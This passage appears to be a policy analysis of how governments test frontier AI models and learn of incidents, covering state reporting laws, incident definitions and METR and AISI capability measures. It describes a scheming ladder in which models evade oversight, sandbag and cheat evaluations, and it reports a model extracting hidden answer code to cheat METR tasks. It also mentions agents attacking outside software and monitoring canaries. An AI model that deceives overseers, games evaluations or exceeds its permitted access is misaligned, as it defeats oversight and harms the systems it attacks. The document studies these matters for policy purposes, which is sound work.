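Evaluators who know how to elicit a frontier model's best performance often learned to do so at a frontier developer, which can pay them far more than the government can. Kratsios proposes bringing in talented people for "tours of duty". This would bring in current knowledge, but evaluators would then be judging companies where they recently worked or hope to work next. They might go easy on a former employer, be too hard on its rivals, or avoid offending a future employer.

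The White House therefore had a legitimate reason to ask whether Burns had a conflict of interest, since the centre tests Anthropic's models, among others. But a director can use standard remedies for such a conflict, such as selling any shares in the company and leaving decisions about its models to a deputy. Some officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, and industry ties had not stopped the administration from choosing David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as its first AI czar. Removing a director after four days also makes recruiting harder, because other researchers see that they could lose the job over a former employer's politics.

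Developers can influence the centre without sending it any staff. OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve the centre's power and give it more resources. The company may value good testing, or it may prefer working with a civilian partner that cannot block a release over working with security agencies that might. Companies give the centre access voluntarily, so it has a reason to keep them content however carefully it vets its employees.

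### Contractors, national laboratories and allies

Hiring private evaluators is the quickest way for a government to add skilled people. The government can then decide what they test and who sees the report, without the risk that a developer paying for the work will limit their access or drop them. The evaluators still need the developer to give them access to its model, and some also want the developer as a client. A draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would have the centre license private auditors and require frontier companies to use one, though not to follow the auditor's advice. The centre would still need enough expertise of its own to recognise a poor audit.

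National laboratories have cleared staff, secure buildings and supercomputers, the areas where private firms are weakest, and the nuclear tests of Claude depended on specialists from the Energy Department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to that department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. A move would improve the centre's resources more than its independence, since another cabinet secretary would be in charge. In October, Lofgren also called the Energy Department's failure to respond to her committee "unacceptable". The federally funded research centres proposed by the Federation of American Scientists have similar strengths and also depend on the government.

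Cooperation with an allied institute can improve a government evaluator's staffing, funding and independence. In July 2026 the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, a week after its launch and four days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best models did so on about 20. Officials in both countries therefore had some idea of what anyone would soon be able to download. The assessment was narrow because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes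 could run.

Most cooperation among the wider group concerns methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published key practices and open questions for measuring AI. Common methods make it easier for one country to use another's results, but adopting them doesn't oblige a country to share its own. According to NIST, the American centre has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. Those instructions give it a reason to withhold results that a foreign regulator might use.

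When an ally runs its own tests, no single government can suppress the findings. The public learned from AISI about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outside software, at a time when the American centre was publishing only on Chinese models. But AISI has access to American models only if the companies agree, and the United States is unlikely to share the secrets needed to test models for nuclear risks or to run tests on its own military networks.

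## What developers tell governments, and how late

A government can't test a model that it doesn't know about. It depends on the developer to reveal that the model exists, or on someone who works there. Companies can send officials four kinds of report:

- plans for training runs and computing centres;
- results of the company's own tests;
- news that a model has turned out to have a dangerous capability;
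- accounts of incidents, in which something has already gone wrong.

Governments get the most warning from developers' plans and the least from incident reports. American lawmakers have nevertheless done the most on incident reporting. Three states have passed laws that set deadlines for reporting incidents, while the federal government proposed collecting developers' plans and then dropped the idea.

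### Plans for training and computing

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of powerful models. The reports covered training activities, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on genetic sequences. The lower threshold could have covered a specialised biology model that the NSA's current cyber benchmark would probably miss.

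In September 2024 the department's export control bureau proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the rule relied partly on the Defense Production Act and would have required companies to answer the bureau's follow-up questions.

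The two thresholds show why the bureau asked about companies' plans. A cluster at the lower limit would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at maximum speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A company could therefore begin and finish a training run between two quarterly reports. But if each report covers the next six months, a run that the company has already planned will first appear three to six months before it starts.

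If a developer began training a model on 1 October, finished it on 1 January and started selling it on 1 July, the bureau would have heard of the run between April and July before training began. That is at least six months before the model was finished and at least a year before it went on sale. Officials would have known little about what the model could do, because computing power is only a rough guide to capability, but they would have known whom to ask and when.

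The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as never finalised, and President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025. The state laws don't replace it. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* asks only for the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Companies renew it every two years or when the details change. It tells officials whom to telephone, but not what to ask about. (The companies will also pay the costs of the office that administers the act, so it should be less exposed to budget fights than the federal testing centre.)

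The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching "high-impact capabilities", or of it becoming known that the model will reach them. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Since a company usually knows its computing budget in advance, the notice can be due before training ends.

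### Test results

Companies used to choose when to publish their safety tests. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which went on sale on 14 May 2024. OpenAI published the system card, a document describing the model's risks and tests, 86 days later, on 8 August.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has since made that delay illegal for large developers, which must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they launch a new model. New York's act has the same requirement. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Illinois chose the same thresholds, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

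A launch summary comes too late for anyone who wants to know about internal models. The California and New York laws both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only by the company's own staff does not require a launch summary. For internal models, large developers send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state, but in New York the state must agree to the change.

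A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A company that found a steep rise in its model's ability to do AI research wouldn't have to mention it unless the company connected the rise to one of those dangers.

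The summaries also do not go to people who test models. California sends them to its Office of Emergency Services, New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois to its emergency management agency. New York's office may forward both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governments. California's law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports to the federal government, but that provision does not cover the summaries, and another lets only staff with a specific need to know see them. A California summary warning of dangerous cyber capabilities might therefore not reach the NSA when it is deciding which models to test.

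The table compares the five sets of rules. The EU's entry on incidents includes its 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Plans | Test results | Incidents | Maximum penalty | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule proposed in 2024 (never in force) | Every quarter, for the next six months | Red-team results | No set deadline | None took effect | Covered |
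| California SB 53 (in force) | None | At launch; internal-use summaries every three months or on the company's schedule | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Summaries and incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None, but the company must file a disclosure statement | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Summaries and incidents |
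| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | None, but the company must file a disclosure statement | At launch; regular internal-use summaries; yearly outside audit from 2028 | 72 hours from learning of it; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Summaries and incidents |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will qualify | Documents for the Commission | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disputed |

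Illinois has the newest state law on frontier AI and the only one that requires outside audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists the penalties and the audit date in its summary of the law.

The American fines are small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. California and New York also require smaller developers of frontier models to report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report. A large company probably complies mainly to protect its reputation or to avoid a public lawsuit by a state attorney general.

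The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers. These powers would let officials check a company's account, which the emergency offices in the American states are poorly equipped to do. But it is unsettled whether the act covers internal use, so the powers may not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

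### Discovering a dangerous capability

Suppose that on 2 January a developer finds that its new model can break into most operating systems. Nobody has misused the model, so there is no incident to report. California's and New York's laws set no separate deadline for reporting such a discovery, and Illinois based much of its law on theirs. The state might not learn of the discovery until it receives a summary at the end of March.

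In 2024 researchers proposed a process for this case, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. (A dual-use capability is one that can serve both attack and defence.) They borrowed it from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, so that the maker can repair it before the public hears. For AI it would work like this:

1. A finder sees evidence of the capability. The finder may be the developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
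2. The finder tells a coordinator, preferably a government office, which collects all such reports.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency responsible for that danger. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, this would be CISA.
4. The agency checks the evidence and, if it is alarming, alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile the developer tightens security around the model.
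5. Defenders use the time before the capability spreads. In the cyber case, they can have the model look for flaws in power grids and water systems and then repair them.

The analogy with software flaws is imperfect because a software company can remove most of the danger by fixing its own program, while an AI company can restrict access to its model but can't stop competitors from building another with the same ability. Defenders therefore have to repair whatever the ability could be used to attack before others acquire it.

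The main uncertainty is how long defenders have. In the proposal's hypothetical case, an adversary catches up after a year and finds most of the important flaws repaired. The gap was shorter in 2026. By 23 July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had completed the same simulated network attack as Claude Mythos Preview, though too rarely to have fully caught up. Defenders who started when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April had 107 days. If an early report had let them start when its internal use began on 24 February, they would have had 149 days, about 40% more.

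Anthropic took something like the last step when it gave Mythos Preview to cybersecurity partners first. A company acting alone can choose good partners, but it doesn't know which government systems are most fragile, as a coordinator would. A coordinator could also notice when three companies report similar discoveries in the same month, which none of them could see from its own models.

Pistillo and Stix, both then at Apollo Research, want reports to begin even earlier. They propose breaking each dangerous capability into precursors, the simpler skills it requires. Evaluators would arrange these in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A developer would report each precursor to a government AI institute when its tests first detected it. The institute would protect the information more strictly as models approached the red line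 and classify it if necessary. Institutes in different countries would then share what they had learned.

The worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. At the safe end, a model can reason about itself and pursue goals. It can then reason about who oversees it, and later about the need to get round that oversight. Closer to the red line, it can hide its abilities or fake good behaviour in tests, first under weak supervision and then under strong supervision. In the last zone, it can cheat in evaluations without anyone noticing.

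The scheme helps officials see what to look for next, which a single threshold can't do. But the early precursors are so general that every frontier model now has them. Officials would learn nothing from a report that a model can reason about itself, and models can already underperform on purpose when instructed to. Only reports on the later zones would still be informative, and the final zone, where a model cheats without anyone noticing, is almost impossible to report because the developer wouldn't know the model had reached it. The idea probably works better for cyber or biology, where testers can check each step against a known result.

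### What counts as an incident

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and it has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke the behaviour don't count.

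Three of the definition's four parts require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model without hurting anyone, the developer would have no duty under this definition to tell the state. Yet few facts matter more to a government tracking who holds frontier models. Other laws on computer intrusions may require a report, but they weren't written with model weights in mind.

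Only the last part can give early warning, and it is narrow. The attack on a public software project in UK AISI's July tests would probably not have qualified, because the agent tried to deceive an outsider instead of its developer, and nobody was hurt.

The federal government adopted a broader definition on October 16, 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to a law firm's account in the National Law Review, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and an incident can count even if nobody is hurt. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

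| Event | Critical safety incident in California or New York? | Control incident under the October practices? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in AISI's July tests attacks a software project | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Only if they deceived OpenAI and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, or if the harm was extreme | Probably |
| Claude attacks real systems after evaluators wrongly tell it that it is in a simulation | Probably not, unless someone is hurt | Arguable, since evaluators had set the task but not meant the real targets |
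| Spies steal weights and nobody is hurt | No | No, because people did it |
| An attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them | Only if serious harm follows | No |
| Staff discover that a model could help build a weapon | No | No |

The category excludes the web page case because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. This keeps the category focused on agents that exceed their authority on their own. But a company may need weeks to find out whether an agent was following hidden instructions, so it would be safer to report the event first and classify it later.

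Under the practices, companies should also keep the evidence that such an investigation needs, including the model's weights, its intermediate versions, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did and wrote in its reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the same faults. Before restarting, the company should show that its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. For a government, the preserved evidence may be as valuable as the report itself, because no one can learn much from an incident without logs.

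Reporting to the government under these practices is voluntary. After meeting any legal duties, companies are to report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage. The federal definition of a reportable incident is therefore broader than the states' definition, but only the states require reporting.

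### How much a deadline changes

New York's 72 hours look much stricter than California's 15 days, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls such provisions "a marked departure" from the Californian law. But both deadlines start only when the developer knows something. The longest lawful delay is:

delay = time to notice + time to recognise that it qualifies + legal deadline

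In AISI's July tests, the first term was three days, from 25 to 28 July. If a developer had been running the tests, and the event had qualified and the developer had recognised this at once, New York's rule would have required a report by 31 July, six days after the misbehaviour began, and California's by 12 August, 18 days after it began.

If the developer instead takes 60 days to notice, the delays are 63 and 75 days, and the shorter deadline saves only 16%. If it never notices, the deadlines make no difference. A government that wants to hear sooner should therefore care at least as much about monitoring inside companies as about the legal deadline. The October practices include monitoring the model, its software and the network, and using "canaries", which are traps that raise an alarm when an agent leaves its permitted area. California and New York require companies to publish a plan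 for identifying incidents, but largely leave its content to them.

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which gives a company room to argue about when that happened. It could maintain that it had discovered only odd network traffic until its lawyers finished their review. New York's 72-hour deadline can also start when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a long internal inquiry doesn't postpone the report. This additional trigger may matter more than New York's shorter deadline.

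An argument for the longer deadline is that after three days a company may not know what happened, and officials could react to an alarming first account that turns out to be wrong. But the first report can be short, since both states ask only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. Companies may file an amended report later.

When an outside evaluator finds the problem, as AISI did, the developer's deadline starts only once the evaluator tells the developer. The state laws put no duty on evaluators, although any member of the public may file a report. They also don't require the developer to tell the company or agency whose computers the model has entered. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger requires a report only to the police or another authority. The October practices are better on this point, because they ask developers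 to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach its target.

The public will wait longest to learn about incidents. California's first yearly incident report is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not whose models were involved. If a developer reports an incident on 2 January 2027, it may not appear in California's published figures until January 2028.

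### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

Companies have three main reasons to stay silent: trade secrets, legal exposure and the danger of leaks. California and New York deal with trade secrets fairly well. Their laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and let companies redact what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions. As a further protection, Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments receive everything but competing developers receive only information on risks, harms and safeguards, not on how a company trains its models.

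Legal exposure is harder to remove. An incident report is a written admission that something went wrong. In Illinois, companies must send it to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The attorney general is also the only official who can seek penalties, so a company will have its lawyers word the report carefully. American aviation avoids this problem for near-misses by sending confidential reports to NASA, which can't punish pilots or airlines. No AI law has a similar arrangement.

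A voluntary system doesn't remove the legal exposure either. The National Law Review article predicts that courts will use the October practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. It also advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, because the practices don't address legal privilege. That is sensible for a company, but it could keep the most useful analysis of an incident from reaching the government.

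The fear of leaks is justified, since a collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would be a target for any foreign intelligence service. Pistillo and Stix also mention a worry that sharing test results could speed up the race between companies, as each learns what the others have achieved. They think a neutral government institute could reduce this risk by keeping the results confidential. Kolt and colleagues would choose who receives reports based on security, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and would let different agencies receive different information. A state emergency office would do well on legal authority but has little experience with frontier models.

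Voluntary reporting works best for near-misses because they are numerous and hard to define, and a company that fears punishment can always decide that an event was trivial. Kolt and colleagues want to encourage such reports by letting developers receive information from others only if they contribute their own. This would attract companies that expect to learn something. However, the leading company, whose reports a government needs most, may expect to give more information than it gets.

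Compulsory reporting is better than voluntary reporting for facts that are easy to define and that a company has a motive to hide, such as the existence of a new model, a large training run or a theft of weights. Careless companies are the least likely to volunteer these facts, and under a voluntary system officials can't tell whether a company that reports nothing has nothing to report. New York and California require companies to report incidents, but they don't require them to report any of these three facts.

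An unusual clause in both state laws could also join the two approaches. California and New York may let companies satisfy their incident rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards. A company that chooses this route breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The October practices probably don't qualify, because they leave reporting to the government optional. If a later version included a firm deadline, state law could make otherwise unenforceable federal guidance binding on companies that chose to follow it. New York would still want its own copy of each report when the federal authorities get theirs.

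### Employees and outsiders inside the company

Employees can tell a government what their company has decided not to report. California's law forbids developers from preventing certain employees from going to the state attorney general or a federal authority, or punishing them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can intervene before the case ends, and an employee who wins may recover legal fees.

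Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's directors and officers see the reports at least every quarter, except for anyone accused in them. An employee who goes directly to the authorities doesn't get these updates, but the attorney general may pass the information to the federal government. This is one of the few official ways the federal government could learn about an internal model without the company's consent.

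The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models, and who may be the first to see an unexpected ability, is covered only if that is also part of the job. Other staff have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and so helps less when a company has built something dangerous without breaking any rule. Illinois also has whistleblower provisions, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

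Employees who come forward also take a personal risk and tend to do so only when they are already alarmed, so a government can't rely on them for routine news. An independent evaluator working inside the company could provide it without waiting for the company to recognise an incident or for an employee to speak up. METR's review of internal models in early 2026 showed that companies can give outsiders this access, but it lasts only as long as the companies agree to it.

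Illinois' auditors will be in a stronger position, since the law guarantees their access and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. But they will report only once a year. If the developer in the example has its audit each December, the auditors might not examine the model until almost 12 months after it was finished and five months after it went on sale. An evaluator based permanently at the company could have examined it in January. That would help a government only if the evaluator's contract let it contact officials before the company had approved the wording.

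## Recognising a sudden jump in capability

When an evaluator inside a company gives officials a new model's test scores, the officials still have to decide whether the scores are alarming. A capability jump is a rise in capability that is either large compared with the established trend or too fast for the institutions meant to respond. Progress can stay on trend and still be too fast for a legislature, so officials can't wait until something surprises them.

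### Four events that look like a jump

A break from trend is a result well above what earlier models' results suggested. Officials can recognise one only if somebody wrote down a forecast beforehand. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, revisited her forecast of AI time horizons after less than two months. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In January the best model's time horizon was about five hours at a 50% success rate. Cotra expected 24 hours by December and put the chance of a figure below about 15 hours at only one in five. By March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she thought her forecast much too conservative.

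Capability can grow quickly without any model departing from a steady trend. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. Officials need to know how long the trend will take to reach a level that worries them.

Sometimes a small gain at each step of a task greatly raises a model's chance of completing the whole task. For example, if a cyberattack has 32 steps and one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack only 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 95% per step it completes 19% of its attempts, and at 98% it completes 52%. Success on the individual steps is the better indicator here, because it rises before the whole attack starts to work.

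A jump can also appear only in public scores. When a developer releases a model that its staff have used for six months, these scores rise suddenly, although progress inside the company may have been gradual. To detect this, a government needs the dates and scores of the developer's internal models.

| Event | Indicator | What the indicator misses |
|---|---|---|
| Break from trend | Gap between a score and an earlier forecast | Fast progress that matches the forecast |
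| Steady, fast trend | Time left before the trend reaches a level of concern | A sudden change of pace |
| Threshold crossed by a small gain | Success on each component step | Dangers that nobody has divided into steps |
| Jump only in what outsiders see | Dates and scores of internal models | Models that the developer keeps secret |

A government that watches only for sudden breaks from the trend will miss capabilities that build up gradually. It may even miss an acceleration, because analysts usually redraw the trend line when new results arrive. Each redrawing moves the line closer to the latest models, so the next large advance looks normal. Analysts can avoid this by keeping the old forecast beside the new one.

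One example of gradual change is the fall in computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce it by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end of that range, and in less than seven months at the high end. Laws that apply only above 10²⁶ operations would gradually stop covering models as capable as those their drafters had in mind. Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse.

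### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is probably the best known, and it works in four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out:

1. Skilled contractors attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs.
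4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours or that it completes every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of a skilled newcomer, who would be slower than someone who already knew the project.

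The method needs tasks that the model fails, and METR has been running out of them. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours, and the low end is roughly the estimate for the model's predecessor. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the acceleration of those months might be real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

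Cheating also makes capability difficult to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected such attempts and whether it counted them as failures. Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models hadn't changed.

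Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers very small and biased. METR accepts part of this criticism, since its tasks need answers that a program can check, and it has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on real work at OpenAI and Google, and finds that horizons there are much shorter and that the gap is widening.

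OpenAI's figures support Naam on the length of task that agents can complete. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours, far below the 16 hours or more that Mythos Preview reached on METR's tasks. The figures support him less clearly on the rate of growth. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, a smaller share than they completed of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. But Naam's finding of slow growth concerns the task length that agents complete 80% of the time. Both findings could be right if agents have become much better at long tasks but remain unreliable on short ones.

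METR updated its measure on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which should ease the problem at 16 hours (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models lag on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Governments should therefore track at least two horizons, one for work that a program can check and one for work that it can't.

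METR's time-horizon chart can't serve as an alarm, because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR doesn't promise to cover every important model. It has named GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time-horizon estimate.

### The Epoch index and the cyber trend

The research organisation Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the index can keep rising after models have mastered the easier ones. Unlike hours of work, its points have no everyday meaning, so analysts mostly look at how many points the best models gain in a year.

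In November the Russian technology site iXBT reported on OpenAI's internal version of the index in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI finds that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two periods only partly overlap, and the difference hardly counts as a break in the trend.

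Anthropic's version shows a much larger change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence that its pace has doubled.

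UK AISI tracks cyber skills separately. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses short, self-contained hacking tasks to estimate a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

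The February estimate is fairly robust, since leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newest models' time horizons are harder to estimate. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable, although it allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. Even with the lower limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks.

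In AISI's December result, two OpenAI models took over a better-protected simulated network in every run. This is consistent with continued rapid progress, but AISI has too few simulated networks to estimate a new doubling time.

### Whether the metric makes the jump

The scoring method can explain many abrupt jumps. In the 32-step attack, an evaluator who counts only completed attacks sees success rise from 3% to 52% as the model's success rate on each step goes from 90% to 98%. If the evaluator instead counts how many steps the model completes before its first failure, the average rises more smoothly, from about 9 to 15 to 23.

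The time horizon has a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated horizons for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. It found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

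This correction probably makes recent progress look faster. By Lee's figures, horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise was in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Over the next 14 months, horizons rose to around 12 hours, through a range where each increase is harder to achieve.

The software used to test a model can also create an apparent leap. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when run with a specialised software layer, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. Anyone who compared the higher score with an older model's score on the neutral layer would wrongly credit the new model with 37 points that came from the software. But the software makes the system more capable, and an attacker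 could build similar tools.

Those who see abrupt jumps as real reasonably reply that consequences can be abrupt even when skills improve gradually. A company locked out of its own network suffers the same harm even if the attackers' model improved smoothly. Officials therefore need both the step count, which gives earlier warning, and the completion rate, which shows when the danger has arrived. The dispute matters most for forecasting, because a jump that comes from scoring is predictable if someone has been measuring the components.

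### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Mythos Preview is the best test case so far. The answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Unclear, because the model is at the edge of what the tasks could measure |
| AISI's cyber time horizon | A clear break from the earlier trends, though GPT-5.5 also exceeded them |
| Benchmark index, public models only | Arguably a single step up, with the pace otherwise unchanged |
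| Benchmark index, with Anthropic's internal models | Part of a lasting acceleration |

AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizons doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it, which does not suggest a dramatic break. The cyber results suggest a sharper break, though some of the difference may be because a model can improve more in cyber than in software generally. GPT-5.5's results make it less likely that the break was specific to Anthropic, but AISI still could not say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

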